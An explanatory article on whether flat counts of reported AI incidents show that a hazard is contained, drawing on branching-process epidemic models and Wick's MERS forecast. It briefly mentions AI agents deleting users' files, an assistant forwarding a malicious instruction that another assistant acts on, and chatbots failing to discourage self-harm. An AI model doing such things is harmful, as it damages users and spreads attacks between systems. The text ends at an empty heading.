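# Flat AI incident counts and chance-delayed outbreaks: how long a quiet record must last before a hazard counts as contained

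## What a flat count of AI incidents can and cannot show

AI incident monitoring collects and studies records of harm from artificial intelligence systems already in use. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long had similar systems. The most important AI figures here come from two public collections. The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, uses human editors to review submissions, mostly press reports. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sorts news articles automatically.

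Suppose a developer has seen no rise for a year in reports of one harm, such as AI agents deleting their users' files. The developer has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough to leave alone, and a regulator has to decide whether to turn to something else. The flat count may mean that the problem is under control, but some infectious diseases produce small, fading clusters for months or years and then a large outbreak, although nothing about the disease has changed. Some AI harms might behave the same way. This is reasoning by analogy, since no published study appears to have applied the epidemic model to counts of AI incidents.

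An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and an incident report is a record of one. A single incident may have many reports. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page shows 45 for OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police to a banned user before a school shooting in British Columbia. A flat count is a number of reported incidents per period that shows no clear rise or fall, whether it is zero or higher. A hazard is a particular way in which AI systems can do harm, such as voice-cloning fraud.

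Official usage differs on "hazard" and "incident". The OECD reserves "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the OECD's definition of an incident and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" both require that harm has happened. A run of near misses would therefore raise the database's count but leave a count based on either of the other two definitions flat.

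### Rising totals, uneven hazards

Recorded AI incidents have risen overall. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), says the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after staying under 100 a year until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded an average of 92 incidents a month in 2022 and 324 in 2025, and Stanford HAI put its peak at 435 in January 2026.

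Later figures suggest the same. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incident numbers in the AI Incident Database from November 2025 to January 2026. The numbering implies 109 more from February to April, and Atherton counted 148 from May to July. By late November 2026 the numbers had reached at least 1836, so at least 218 were added in just under four months. The running total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* was about 18,935 around November 10 and about 19,565 on December 2. That total is not comparable with the monthly averages, because it includes hazards in the OECD's sense. One December entry is Elon Musk's warning, in interviews, that AI could end humanity.

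It is hard to say how much of the growth reflects more harm. In November 2024 the monitor replaced its older classification software with language models, so a comparison of 2022 with 2025 spans a change in method. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an effort to relabel the older entries in the new way. According to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, while a conference presentation on the monitor, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes that share as stable. Either way, incident coverage has not grown faster than AI coverage in general. This comparison covers only news, though, and the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

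Individual hazards can follow different trends from the total. Booth (2026), in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reported that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, even though total incidents rose by more than half. Incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some have a growing share, some have a shrinking share, and some come and go.

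*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found 75 self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of months. The monthly count was essentially flat from December 2020 to November 2024. Hazards like this one, with few incidents and no visible trend, raise the question of how much a quiet record can show.

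### Contained and rare are different claims

"Under control" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first meaning concerns spread. Some incidents start independently, and epidemiologists would call these introductions. Others are caused by an earlier incident, as when one AI assistant emails a malicious instruction to another, which acts on it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further incidents that one incident directly causes. If R is below one, every chain of incidents eventually dies out, and the hazard is contained. If R is above one, a chain can keep growing until something changes, though any particular chain may still die out.

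The other meaning of "contained" is that independent failures are rare enough to tolerate. When a self-driving car hits a cyclist, the collision doesn't usually cause another car to hit someone else. R is about zero, so the hazard is contained in the technical sense however many cyclists are hurt. In that case people want to know the collision rate, and the evidence for it is the number of collisions per mile driven.

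Evidence about R has to come from what each incident led to, which a yearly count does not record. When R is below one, an introduction leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R) incidents, counting itself. A hazard with 12 introductions a year and no spread produces 12 incidents a year. So does a hazard with 3 introductions a year and an R of 0.75, on average, because each introduction leads to an average of 4 incidents. But the second hazard is much closer to self-sustaining spread. If its R rises from 0.75 to 0.9, its yearly average rises from 12 to 30, and if R passes one, there is no stable average.

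The reverse case matters more to a regulator. A hazard with an R of 2 that is introduced only once every few years may leave an empty record for a long time, even though it is not contained.

### What goes into a count

Even for a hazard that does not spread, the number in the database is several steps away from the harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham and colleagues separate the same three influences on a raw count, which combine by multiplication:

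reported incidents = reporting fraction × exposure × harm per unit of exposure

A flat count of reported incidents shows only that the product of three quantities stayed the same. The first is exposure, the amount of use in which the harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The second is harm per unit of exposure, the number of incidents per mile or conversation. The third is the reporting fraction, the share of real incidents that reach the record. The table uses invented numbers for a chatbot hazard with 12 reported incidents in each of two years.

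| | Conversations | Incidents per million conversations | Real incidents | Reporting fraction | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 120 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Second year, if harm halves | 1 million | 60 | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Second year, if harm is steady | 2 million | 60 | 120 | 10% | 12 |
| Second year, if harm doubles | 3 million | 80 | 240 | 5% | 12 |

In the last row, the chatbot has become safer per conversation, but twice as many people are harmed. Whether this counts as "control" depends on who is asking. A developer comparing two versions of a model will care about the rate, while a health ministry will care about the total of 240.

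If the fraction of incidents that get reported stays constant, it cancels out in any comparison between years. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute numbers. A flat count would then mean that total harm was flat and, if use was growing, that there was less harm per use. But there is good reason to doubt that the reporting fraction stayed constant.

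Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 2.4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024, and 4 million in 2025, in which a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The estimates come from OpenAI's published figures, extended by assumption to other companies' chatbots. The AI Incident Database held 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of these conversations grew by a factor of about 1.7 and the entries by a factor of 6, so the number of entries per conversation rose roughly 3.6 times. At the 2024 rate of reporting, 2025 would have brought 3 or 4 entries, which most readers would have called flat. The estimates are rough, and half of the 12 entries were safety tests or composite accounts rather than individual cases. But even if the estimates are off by a factor of several, the database captured only a tiny fraction of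 these conversations.

The fraction of incidents that get reported can rise or fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, notes that public attention to AI brings in more reports, but that individual incidents may draw less coverage as AI becomes routine. Editors' choices also affect the count. The May–July batch in the AI Incident Database includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton, the editor, noticed election stories there and worked backward through the local press. The cluster is therefore little evidence of whether such incidents had become more common there.

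The unit of counting can also hide growth. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count a recurring failure as one incident or many as an open problem. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organizations reported any AI incident in both 2024 and 2025, so counting affected organizations would have shown no change. But among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five of them rose from 30% to 50%.

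Chance alone can also keep a count flat. Suppose the true average for a hazard rises by half, from four reported incidents a year to six. If the incidents are independent, there is still about a 28% chance that the next year brings four or fewer. With numbers this small, a flat count is weak evidence that the hazard has not grown, even when the reporting is perfect.

### Three explanations of a flat line

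A flat count for a particular hazard could have any of three explanations, alone or in combination.

A flat count may mean that the hazard is contained. In that case, R is below one, introductions arrive at a steady pace, and any chains they start die out. Developers hope for this reading, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining harm is tolerable, because a contained hazard can produce a count that is flat at zero or well above it.

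*The hazard spreads but has not yet taken off.* R is above one, but each chain so far has died out by chance. This is quite likely when a few incidents cause most of the spread and the typical incident causes none. W. David Wick uses the term "kindling period" for the chance-driven delay before such an outbreak takes off. During this period, the record can look much as it would under containment, with an occasional incident, perhaps a small cluster, and then none.

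The history of deepfakes (synthetic video, images or audio of real people) resembles this pattern but is probably not an example of it. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database stayed near zero from 2017 through 2022 and surged in 2023. They link the shift to the release of better generation tools. If they are right, the hazard itself changed, and chance had little to do with the delay. The case shows that incident counts can surge within months after more than five years near zero, but not that this has ever happened with an unchanged AI hazard.

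A count of AI incidents can stay flat while people are being harmed. Abraham and colleagues divide the development of an AI hazard into stages, the first of which has no recorded incidents. They insist on treating that lack of records as "absence of evidence" and not as "evidence of absence". Some harms almost never appear in databases that draw on the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, lists emotional dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion among the harms that build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. We should expect a flat count near zero for such harms, however common they are.

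How much we learn by waiting longer depends on why the count is flat. If the hazard can spread and incidents are reported well, each further quiet year makes luck a less plausible explanation. If the harm never reaches the record, we learn almost nothing from another quiet year. If one incident can't cause another, a delayed outbreak isn't possible, and we only need to estimate the rate of incidents.

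## How a spreading hazard can stay quiet for a long time by chance

R is an average, and the number of people each case infects can vary widely. Epidemiologists use a model called a branching process to work out how often chains of infection die out by chance, and how long a disease with an R above one can stay quiet as a result.

### The branching process

The process begins with a single case introduced from outside. That case infects a random number of people, who form the next generation. Each of them infects a random number of others, drawn independently from the same distribution. The model assumes there are always enough people left to infect, which is reasonable while cases are few.

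*Branching Processes*, an account of the method's role in epidemiology, explains that if R stays fixed above one, the chain either dies out or grows exponentially. The chance that it dies out is the extinction probability, p_e, and the chance that it grows exponentially is q = 1 − p_e.

To find p_e, suppose the first case infects n people. Each of them starts a separate chain, and the original chain dies out only if all n of those do, which has probability p_e^n. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

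p_e = P(0) + P(1) p_e + P(2) p_e² + P(3) p_e³ + …

where P(n) is the chance that a case infects exactly n others. The value p_e = 1 always solves this equation. When R is above one there is also a smaller solution, and that is the true extinction probability.

Suppose nine cases in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 20 people, so that R is 2. The equation becomes p_e = 0.9 + 0.1 p_e^20, and the smaller solution is about 0.92, so more than nine introductions in ten die out. If every case infected exactly two people, R would also be 2, but no chain could die out.

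Real diseases fall between these extremes. If all cases are equally infectious and infect others at random, the number of people each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, and an R of 2 gives a p_e of about 0.20. Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025), in *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, simulated a population of limited size and got nearly the same answer. With 512 people to infect and an R of 2, about 20% of outbreaks stayed small when they started from one case, and about 4% did when they started from two. The second figure is roughly 0.2 × 0.2, the expected result if the two chains of infection die out independently.

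The branching process leaves out many details, including the order in which high-risk people catch the disease. *Hotspot model shows how location-based superspreading accelerates and reshapes epidemics* compares it with a more detailed simulation of individuals and finds that the two agree on the probability of an outbreak. The omitted details seem to matter only later, when extinction is already very unlikely, so the branching process is a fair guide to the quiet phase but a poor guide to the spread that follows.

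### Wick's model of superspreaders

In the 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a sick person spent one night at the Amoy Gardens apartment complex in Hong Kong and infected more than 300 people. Most SARS patients infected few or none. *Stopping the SuperSpreader Epidemic* (Wick, 2018; text dated 2013) reduces this pattern to a model with two kinds of case.

In Wick's main example, 95.6% of cases infect an average of 0.7 people each, and the other 4.4% infect an average of 30. The overall average is 0.956 × 0.7 + 0.044 × 30, or about 2. This is R0, the value of R when nobody does anything to stop the spread. The variance of the number infected per case is 38.4, compared with about 2 for a Poisson distribution with the same average.

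The rare superspreaders cause about two thirds of all infections. Without them the disease would die out, because ordinary cases infect only 0.7 other people on average. A new chain nearly always starts with an ordinary case, so it usually needs to produce a superspreader to keep going. Wick found that 88% to 91% of chains die out, depending on assumptions about how long people stay infectious.

The table gives Wick's extinction probabilities. Ordinary cases infect 0.7 people on average throughout. The share of superspreaders follows from the other numbers.

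| R0 | Average infected by a superspreader | Superspreaders as a share of cases | p_e, exponential periods (formula) | p_e, normal periods (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7 | 20.6% | 0.751 | 0.624 |
| 2.0 | 10 | 14.0% | 0.803 | 0.719 |
| 2.0 | 15 | 9.1% | 0.851 | 0.788 |
| 2.0 | 30 | 4.4% | 0.913 | 0.882 |
| 1.2 | 7 | 7.9% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| 1.2 | 30 | 1.7% | 0.980 | 0.967 |

The two columns of probabilities differ in how the incubation and infectious periods vary between people. The formula needs exponential distributions, under which a few people stay infectious much longer than the rest. Wick thinks this is unrealistic and prefers the last column, where the periods follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. Wick ran each of those simulations 10,000 times, stopping a run when the chain died out, reached 500 current cases or lasted four years.

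Wick compares the main example with an epidemic in which all cases are alike, and gives that epidemic an extinction probability (p_e) of about 0.2. This is the Poisson figure, which belongs with the last column. With exponential infectious periods, an R0 of 2 and identical cases give a p_e of 0.5, because the varying periods already make the spread uneven. Superspreaders therefore raise p_e from about 0.2 to 0.88 under the more realistic assumption behind the Poisson figure, and from 0.5 to 0.91 with exponential periods.

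In Wick's model, a disease breaks out sooner when superspreaders are more common. In the rows with an R0 of 2, p_e is lowest where superspreaders are most common, because each one then infects fewer people. If superspreaders instead continue to infect 30 people each and their share rises from 4.4% to 10%, R0 rises from 2 to 3.6, and the formula gives a p_e of 0.81 instead of 0.91. Wick's result is therefore consistent with models in which outbreaks come sooner as superspreaders become more common. The quiet phase gets longer when the same average spread depends on fewer, larger events.

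### The exact solution

The exponential case has an exact solution because exponential waiting times are memoryless. However long someone has been infectious, their remaining infectious time follows the same distribution as at the start.

Take an infectious person who infects R_j others on average. The next thing to happen is either that the person stops being infectious, with probability 1/(1 + R_j), or that they infect someone, with probability R_j/(1 + R_j). If they infect someone, the chain dies out only if the new person's chain does, which has probability p_e, and the original person's remaining infections also come to nothing. Because there is no memory, the chance of the latter is the same as it was at the start. Call it r_j. Then

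r_j = 1/(1 + R_j) + [R_j/(1 + R_j)] × p_e × r_j

which simplifies to r_j = 1/(1 + R_j q). Write R_l for the average number infected by an ordinary case and R_h for the average infected by a superspreader. Averaging r_j over the two kinds of case gives p_e, and the result is a quadratic equation with the solution

p_e = 1 + ψ

ψ = 2(1 − R0) / [B + √(B² − 4(1 − R0) R_l R_h)]

B = R_l + R_h − R_l R_h

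The final formula in Wick's paper contains a misprint. The version here solves Wick's quadratic and reproduces the table.

In the main example, B is 0.7 + 30 − 21 = 9.7 and the square root is about 13.35, so ψ is −2/23.05, or −0.087, and p_e is 0.913. Based on the separate values of r_j, a chain takes off about 6% of the time if it begins with an ordinary case and about 72% of the time if it begins with a superspreader.

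### How realistic the example is

Epidemiologists often summarize uneven spread with the dispersion parameter, k. They assume that the number of people each case infects follows a negative binomial distribution with mean R and variance R + R²/k. A small k means a large variance, and as k grows the distribution approaches the Poisson. Wick's main example has the same variance as a negative binomial with a k of about 0.11. Putting that k into the general equation gives a p_e of 0.88, so the result doesn't depend much on assuming exactly two kinds of case.

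Such values occur in real diseases. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k for COVID-19 at around 0.1, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 if R0 was 2.5. At that level, about 10% of infected people may have caused 80% of the spread.

In models fitted to particular diseases, most introductions also die out. *Reconstruction of the transmission dynamics of the first COVID-19 epidemic wave* simulated COVID-19 in Thailand and found that 64% of introductions died out within 30 days, after 9.6 days on average. In 78% of those, the first case infected nobody. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* simulated outbreaks of a hantavirus that can pass between people. Without control measures, more than 70% of the outbreaks died out within 120 days at an R0 of 2.12, and more than 60% did at an R0 of 3.35.

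### How long the quiet lasts

Each introduction is a separate trial with a probability q of taking off. As Rapallo and colleagues explain, the number of introductions up to and including the first success follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 1/q. Multiplying by the average interval between introductions gives Wick's formula for the wait:

mean wait = (interval between introductions) / q

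If introductions arrive at a rate λ and each takes off with probability q, the take-off rate θ is λq and the mean wait for the first take-off is 1/θ. In the last row of Wick's table, p_e is 0.98 with exponential periods, so q is 0.02 and the first take-off needs 50 introductions on average. With one introduction every 3 days, the mean wait is 150 days.

How soon an epidemic starts depends as much on how often the disease enters a country as on the disease itself. Rapallo and colleagues give the example of a disease with a q of 0.1. If it enters a country 500 times in one day, an epidemic will almost certainly begin that day. If it enters once every few months, it may take years to cause one.

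The mean is also a poor guide to any single case. When introductions arrive at random at a steady rate, the wait for one to take off follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that none has taken off by time t is e^(−θt). With a mean of 150 days, there is an 18% chance of take-off in the first 30 days, an even chance by day 104, and a 9% chance that nothing has taken off after a year. The time already waited does not change the expected further wait, so if a year passes without take-off and R is still 1.2, the average further wait is still 150 days.

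One of Wick's simulations of this kindling period, with an R0 of 1.2, produced only scattered cases for a year before the outbreak. The virus's properties stayed the same throughout the run. When Wick repeated the simulation with different random numbers, the timing of the outbreak varied widely.

The formula gives the time when the introduction that will take off arrives, but an observer would notice it only later. A chain growing at an average rate with an R of 1.2 needs about 25 generations to increase a hundredfold. With the incubation and infectious periods that Wick took from SARS, a generation lasts roughly a week, so the hundredfold increase takes about six months. With an R of 2, it takes about seven generations.

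Chains that take off tend to grow faster than average at first, though, which shortens the delay. In Wick's main example with exponential periods, 37% of the chains that take off begin with a superspreader, compared with 4.4% of all chains. In the Thai simulation, outbreaks with superspreading events usually grew faster than the others.

Partial control can prolong the quiet without ending the danger. Wick measures an intervention by how much of the take-off probability it removes:

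efficacy = (p_e with the intervention − p_e without it) / (1 − p_e without it)

Suppose a disease enters 1,000 cities, and isolating patients raises p_e from 0.7 to 0.9. The number of cities with an epidemic falls from 300 to 100, so the efficacy is 67%, even though R may still be above one. If the disease keeps arriving in one place, isolation delays the epidemic. If it moved Wick's main example to the last row of the table, the mean wait would go from about 35 days to 150. Wick argues that the extra time could be used to find the source of the infections. But officials who saw five quiet months after introducing isolation could easily think they had contained the disease.

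### Why fading chains look like containment

The small clusters themselves may not reveal the danger. Among chains of infection that die out, those of a disease with an R of 1.5 need not be larger or last longer than those of a disease with an R of 0.7.

Waxman and Nouvellet (2019), in *Sub- or supercritical transmissibilities in a finite disease outbreak*, show that every R above one has a partner below one. If we look only at chains that died out, the two produce exactly the same distribution of cluster sizes and the same distribution of durations. With a negative binomial distribution, the partner is

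apparent R = p_e^(1 + 1/k) × R

For an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.1, p_e is about 0.93 and the apparent R is about 0.69. Someone who studied only the faded clusters would see an average of 0.69 new cases per case and clusters of about 3.3 people, just as they would if the disease were contained with an R of 0.69. Similarly, the fading chains in Wick's main example with exponential periods have an apparent R of about 0.70, although R0 is 2.

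A case that infects many people will probably start at least one chain that survives, so it rarely appears in a chain that died out. Among all cases, the chance of infecting n people is P(n). Among cases in chains that died out, it is P(n) × p_e^(n−1), where p_e is the chance that a chain started by one case dies out. With a p_e of 0.93, cases that infect 20 people are only about a quarter as common in chains that died out as among all cases. Because of this selection, a quiet record underrepresents the large events that make the disease dangerous.

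This similarity is a general property of branching processes. Waxman and Nouvellet trace the idea to Kendall's 1956 work, and *Heterogeneous network epidemics* applies a version of it to epidemics with several types of case.

The sizes of the clusters can narrow R to two values, one below 1 and one above, but only the number of chains that have died out helps to choose between them. With an R of 0.69 every chain must die out, while with an R of 1.5 each has a 93% chance of dying out. The probability that ten chains all die out is therefore 1 in the first case and about 0.5 in the second, so a record of ten faded clusters is only about twice as likely if the disease is contained.

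Waxman and Nouvellet calculate that, counterintuitively, after seeing one outbreak die out, we should think an R above 2 more probable if the outbreak had one case than if it had ten. A single case that infected nobody is weak evidence about R, because this often happens even with a very infectious disease. But if R were well above 2, a chain that reached ten cases would probably have kept growing, so a chain that stopped there suggests a lower R.

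### Close to the threshold

The quiet phase is longest when R is just above one. There, q is approximately 2(R − 1) divided by the variance in the number of people each case infects. As R falls towards one, q falls towards zero and the mean wait grows without limit. Uneven spread lengthens the wait further because it increases the variance, which lowers q.

The table uses the general equation for p_e. The waits assume one introduction a month.

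| R | q, Poisson | q, k = 0.1 | Mean wait, k = 0.1 | Apparent R of faded chains, k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 9 months | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.068 | 15 months | 0.69 |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 0.017 | 5 years | 0.91 |
| 1.01 | 0.020 | 0.0018 | 46 years | 0.99 |

No fixed period of quiet can therefore rule out every R above one. At best it can rule out values above some chosen level. Missing a hazard with an R of 1.01 is less serious than missing a faster-spreading one, because it grows very slowly even once it takes off, and a small improvement in safeguards would contain it. But if R is rising, a value just above one may soon be much higher.

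Small and large outbreaks also become harder to tell apart near the threshold. When R is well above one, some outbreaks in a limited population infect a handful of people and the rest infect a large part of the population. In the smallest populations that Rapallo and colleagues studied, this second group appeared only once R0 reached about 1.15 to 1.17. In a population of 1,000, the largest tenth of outbreaks had at least 39 cases at an R0 of 0.98, 49 at 1.00 and 63 at 1.02, with no sharp change as R0 passed one. *Modelling the Effects of Treatment Failure on the Minor Outbreak Duration* also notes that a disease with an R0 near one can persist for a long time with only a few cases.

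Control measures can similarly make small outbreaks harder to distinguish from large ones. Rapallo and colleagues also ran a detailed simulation of COVID-19 in the Italian region of Piedmont, with 4,350 simulated people and two initial infections. Without restrictions, about 90% of runs became large epidemics and the rest clearly did not. When the simulation followed the actual dates of school closures and lockdown, outbreaks of every size up to about 1,800 people appeared, and the gap between small and large ones was much less distinct.

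Some superspreading may be more extreme than a negative binomial distribution allows. If very large events are common enough, the variance is infinite. In *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events*, Falcó and Corral (2021) studied that case and found that the sharp division between diseases that must die out and diseases that can survive appears only as time goes to infinity. Over any limited period, the chance that an outbreak is still going changes smoothly as R passes one.

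### When R rises slowly past one

Wick's model keeps R constant, but R can drift upwards, for example as fewer parents vaccinate their children. Chance then adds a delay between R passing one and the first large outbreak. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues call this bifurcation delay in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence* (2016). They modeled a disease whose R0 rises at a steady rate while occasional infections arrive from outside, and compared their equations with 1,000 simulations for each of 7,200 combinations of settings.

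Epidemics begin at a rate equal to the rate of introductions multiplied by the current value of q. Just after R passes one, q is close to zero, so early introductions nearly always fail to start an epidemic. As R rises, each introduction becomes more likely to start one.

Suppose there are 12 introductions a year and R starts at one and rises by 0.1 a year. With a k of 1, the unevenness that exponential infectious periods produce by themselves, the chance that an outbreak has taken off reaches 50% after a little over a year, when R is about 1.1. With more uneven spread, at a k of 0.1, this takes about 2 years and 8 months, and R is by then close to 1.3. Uneven spread therefore lengthens the quiet period and lets the disease become more infectious before anyone sees an outbreak. In simulations, Dibble and colleagues found that longer delays led to larger epidemics for a given disease and population.

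The delay depends mainly on how often infections arrive and how fast R0 is rising. When introductions are rare, the delay is mostly the time until the next one, and by then R0 may be so high that an epidemic is almost certain. There may be no small clusters beforehand to warn of it. When introductions are frequent, how fast R0 rises matters more. A series of small outbreaks is then likely before the large one, and Dibble and colleagues suggest that monitoring systems might be able to use these outbreaks to detect the approaching threshold.

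The delay also complicates the response. After a measles epidemic, health officials might try to restore the vaccination rate to its level just before the outbreak. Dibble and colleagues point out that this may not be enough. Years earlier, when the vaccination rate was higher, R0 may already have risen above 1, and the lack of an outbreak between then and the epidemic may have been luck.

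## The MERS forecast as a test of the argument

In May 2014 Wick used the superspreader model to forecast a pandemic of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), but none occurred. MERS is a coronavirus infection that people catch from dromedary camels and sometimes from one another, especially in hospitals. It has killed more than a third of known patients since 2012. The case records since then are good enough to show where the forecast went wrong and what evidence could have corrected it.

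### From a quiet year to a forecast

Between September 2012 and late July 2013, countries reported 91 MERS cases, some of them in small clusters. In *The Lancet* that July, Breban and colleagues used 55 cases to estimate an R0 of about 0.7. In August Wick agreed that R0 was below one but distrusted the method, which assumed no superspreaders. By one reading of the data, one of the 26 clusters had 24 cases. When Wick simulated a disease with an R0 of 0.7 and equally infectious cases, only 0.4% to 1.3% of clusters were that large. Wick suspected that the Lancet model had a low R0 because it had in effect ignored the big cluster. But Wick's own best fit, in which superspreaders infected about 18 people each, also put R0 below one, at 0.81.

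In April 2014, more than 260 people fell ill with MERS, compared with a handful the previous April. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) listed five possible reasons: better detection, more infections from animals, lapses in hospital infection control, a change in the virus, and false positive tests. Virologists who sequenced the virus found no suspicious mutations. In May 2014, Wick added chance as a sixth possible reason in *Stopping the SuperSpreader Epidemic, Part II* (Wick, 2018). The monthly counts had much the same shape as the year-long kindling period Wick had simulated nine months earlier.

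Wick fitted three versions of the model to the monthly case counts from January 2013 to April 2014. The first assumed a constant rate of introductions, and its best fit had an R0 of 1.0. The second let the rate vary from month to month and fit much better, with a best R0 of 1.44. The third also let the size of superspreading events follow a power law, which allows extremely large ones. Its best R0 was again 1.44, and it fit better than the first version but worse than the second.

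These results were fragile. Monthly counts do not show who infected whom, so Wick had to guess the number of introductions from notes in an online case list. The search covered only eight to ten values of each parameter, which is why the same R0 came up twice. Wick could not attach a confidence level to the answer, and later admitted that without the data from the last two weeks of April, the fit would not have supported an R0 above one.

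Wick nevertheless concluded that MERS was at or past the threshold and would cause a pandemic if nothing else changed, though health agencies would probably control it quickly, as they had SARS. Wick warned that a dip in May or a quiet summer would be no reason to relax. On May 14 an emergency committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) had declined to declare an international emergency. The committee thought the situation had become more serious but saw "no evidence of sustained human-to-human transmission". Wick thought the committee had overlooked the role of chance and was betting that a one-off event, such as a wave of camel births or a lapse in hospital hygiene, had caused the spike.

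Wick had also changed position on 2013. The early data had seemed to point to an R0 below one, but Wick now found that they were also consistent with an R0 above one.

### Why estimates made during an outbreak run low

In *Stopping the SuperSpreader Epidemic, Part III*, also from 2014, Wick (2018) asked whether better data would allow a reliable forecast. Wick simulated 1,000 epidemics with a true R0 of 1.4. About 2% of cases were superspreaders, who infected an average of 55 people each, while the rest infected an average of 0.3. Wick stopped each run at 2,000 cases and assumed that investigators knew exactly who had infected whom.

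The obvious estimate of R0, the average number of people each case has infected, was below one in every run. The cases include everyone infected by another case, plus the introductions, who were not. The number of people infected by other cases is therefore always smaller than the total number of cases, so the average is below one however infectious the disease is.

Wick attributed the bias mainly to the cut-off. In a fast-growing epidemic, many cases are recent and have not finished infecting others, so they pull the average down. When Wick drew 2,000 cases directly from the same distribution, without running an epidemic and cutting it short, the bias largely disappeared.

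Wick compared four ways of estimating R0. Two of them use maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

| Method | Bias | Average estimate (true value 1.4) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −0.586 | 0.81 | 0.617 |
| Maximum likelihood | −0.464 | 0.94 | 0.478 |
| Model fitted to logarithms of the numbers infected | −0.264 | 1.14 | 0.317 |
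| Maximum likelihood with infectious periods | 0.040 | 1.44 | 0.319 |

The standard error here combines bias with random variation. The last method removes almost all the bias because it uses the dates when each person's infectious period began and ended. These dates distinguish a patient who infected nobody in two weeks from one who became infectious yesterday.

False alarms were rare. Wick ran another 1,000 simulations with an R0 of 0.8, and only about 4% would have led someone to announce a pandemic. Other sources of error also make false reassurance more likely. If investigators miss a link between two patients, the second looks like a separate introduction, and the estimate of R0 falls. Very early estimates also tend to be low, because few superspreaders have appeared yet.

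But the 4% applies to a method that uses detailed contact records, while the May 2014 forecast used monthly counts. Wick did not test how often that cruder method raises a false alarm, so the 4% does not show how much to trust the forecast.

### The record since 2014

ECDC's *MERS-CoV worldwide overview* (2026) counts 2,649 cases and 960 deaths from April 2012 to the end of August 2026, most of them in Saudi Arabia. WHO EMRO (2026), the bulletin of WHO's regional office for the Eastern Mediterranean, divides the Saudi cases into primary cases, which roughly correspond to introductions, and secondary cases, which were caught from other people.

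| Period | Primary | Secondary | All cases | Secondary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 71 | 91 | 162 | 56% |
| 2014 | 292 | 370 | 662 | 56% |
| 2015 | 234 | 219 | 453 | 48% |
| 2016 | 163 | 84 | 247 | 34% |
| 2019 | 128 | 77 | 205 | 38% |
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| 2012 to April 2026 | 1,227 | 990 | 2,226 | 44% |

In 2014 introductions and secondary cases both rose about fourfold, so the secondary share did not change. If the epidemic had been taking off, that share should have risen, because only secondary cases multiply. The steady share fits improved detection, or more infections from camels, better than it fits Wick's explanation. This evidence is not conclusive, since yearly totals could hide a short burst of spread in April.

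The largest outbreak outside the Arabian Peninsula came a year later. A man who had traveled in the Middle East brought MERS to South Korea in May 2015, and 186 people caught it, mostly hospital patients, and 36 died. According to *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting*, the first patient infected 30 people. Those 30 infected 124 others, an average of 4.1 each, but the 124 infected only 24, and the 24 infected one. The outbreak was over by late July.

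Wick's model predicts both superspreading on this scale and the possibility that such a chain dies out. The falling numbers suggest that control measures worked, but luck could have contributed. If 2% of cases are superspreaders, a group of 124 cases has about an 8% chance of containing none.

Published values of R for the Korean outbreak differ widely. *Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Transmission*, a 2020 review, cites 8.1, compared with 0.45 for Saudi Arabia overall. *Exploration of Superspreading Events in 2015 MERS-CoV Outbreak in Korea* obtained 0.96 or 1.06, depending on how it handled cases with several possible sources of infection. The values near one are weak evidence about whether MERS can sustain itself, because any finished outbreak that began with one person and reached 186 cases averages 185/186, or 0.995, infections per case.

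A better estimate comes from many separate chains. *Estimating the reproduction number and transmission heterogeneity from the size distribution* grouped 174 virus samples from 2013 to 2015 into 140 clusters with identical genetic sequences. It estimated R at 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70, and k at 0.14, assuming that surveillance had detected every infection. In the systematic review *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, 10 of 11 estimates of k for MERS were below one. So Wick was right that a few patients cause most of the spread, but wrong about the average number of people each patient infects.

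### An explanation that fits any quiet period

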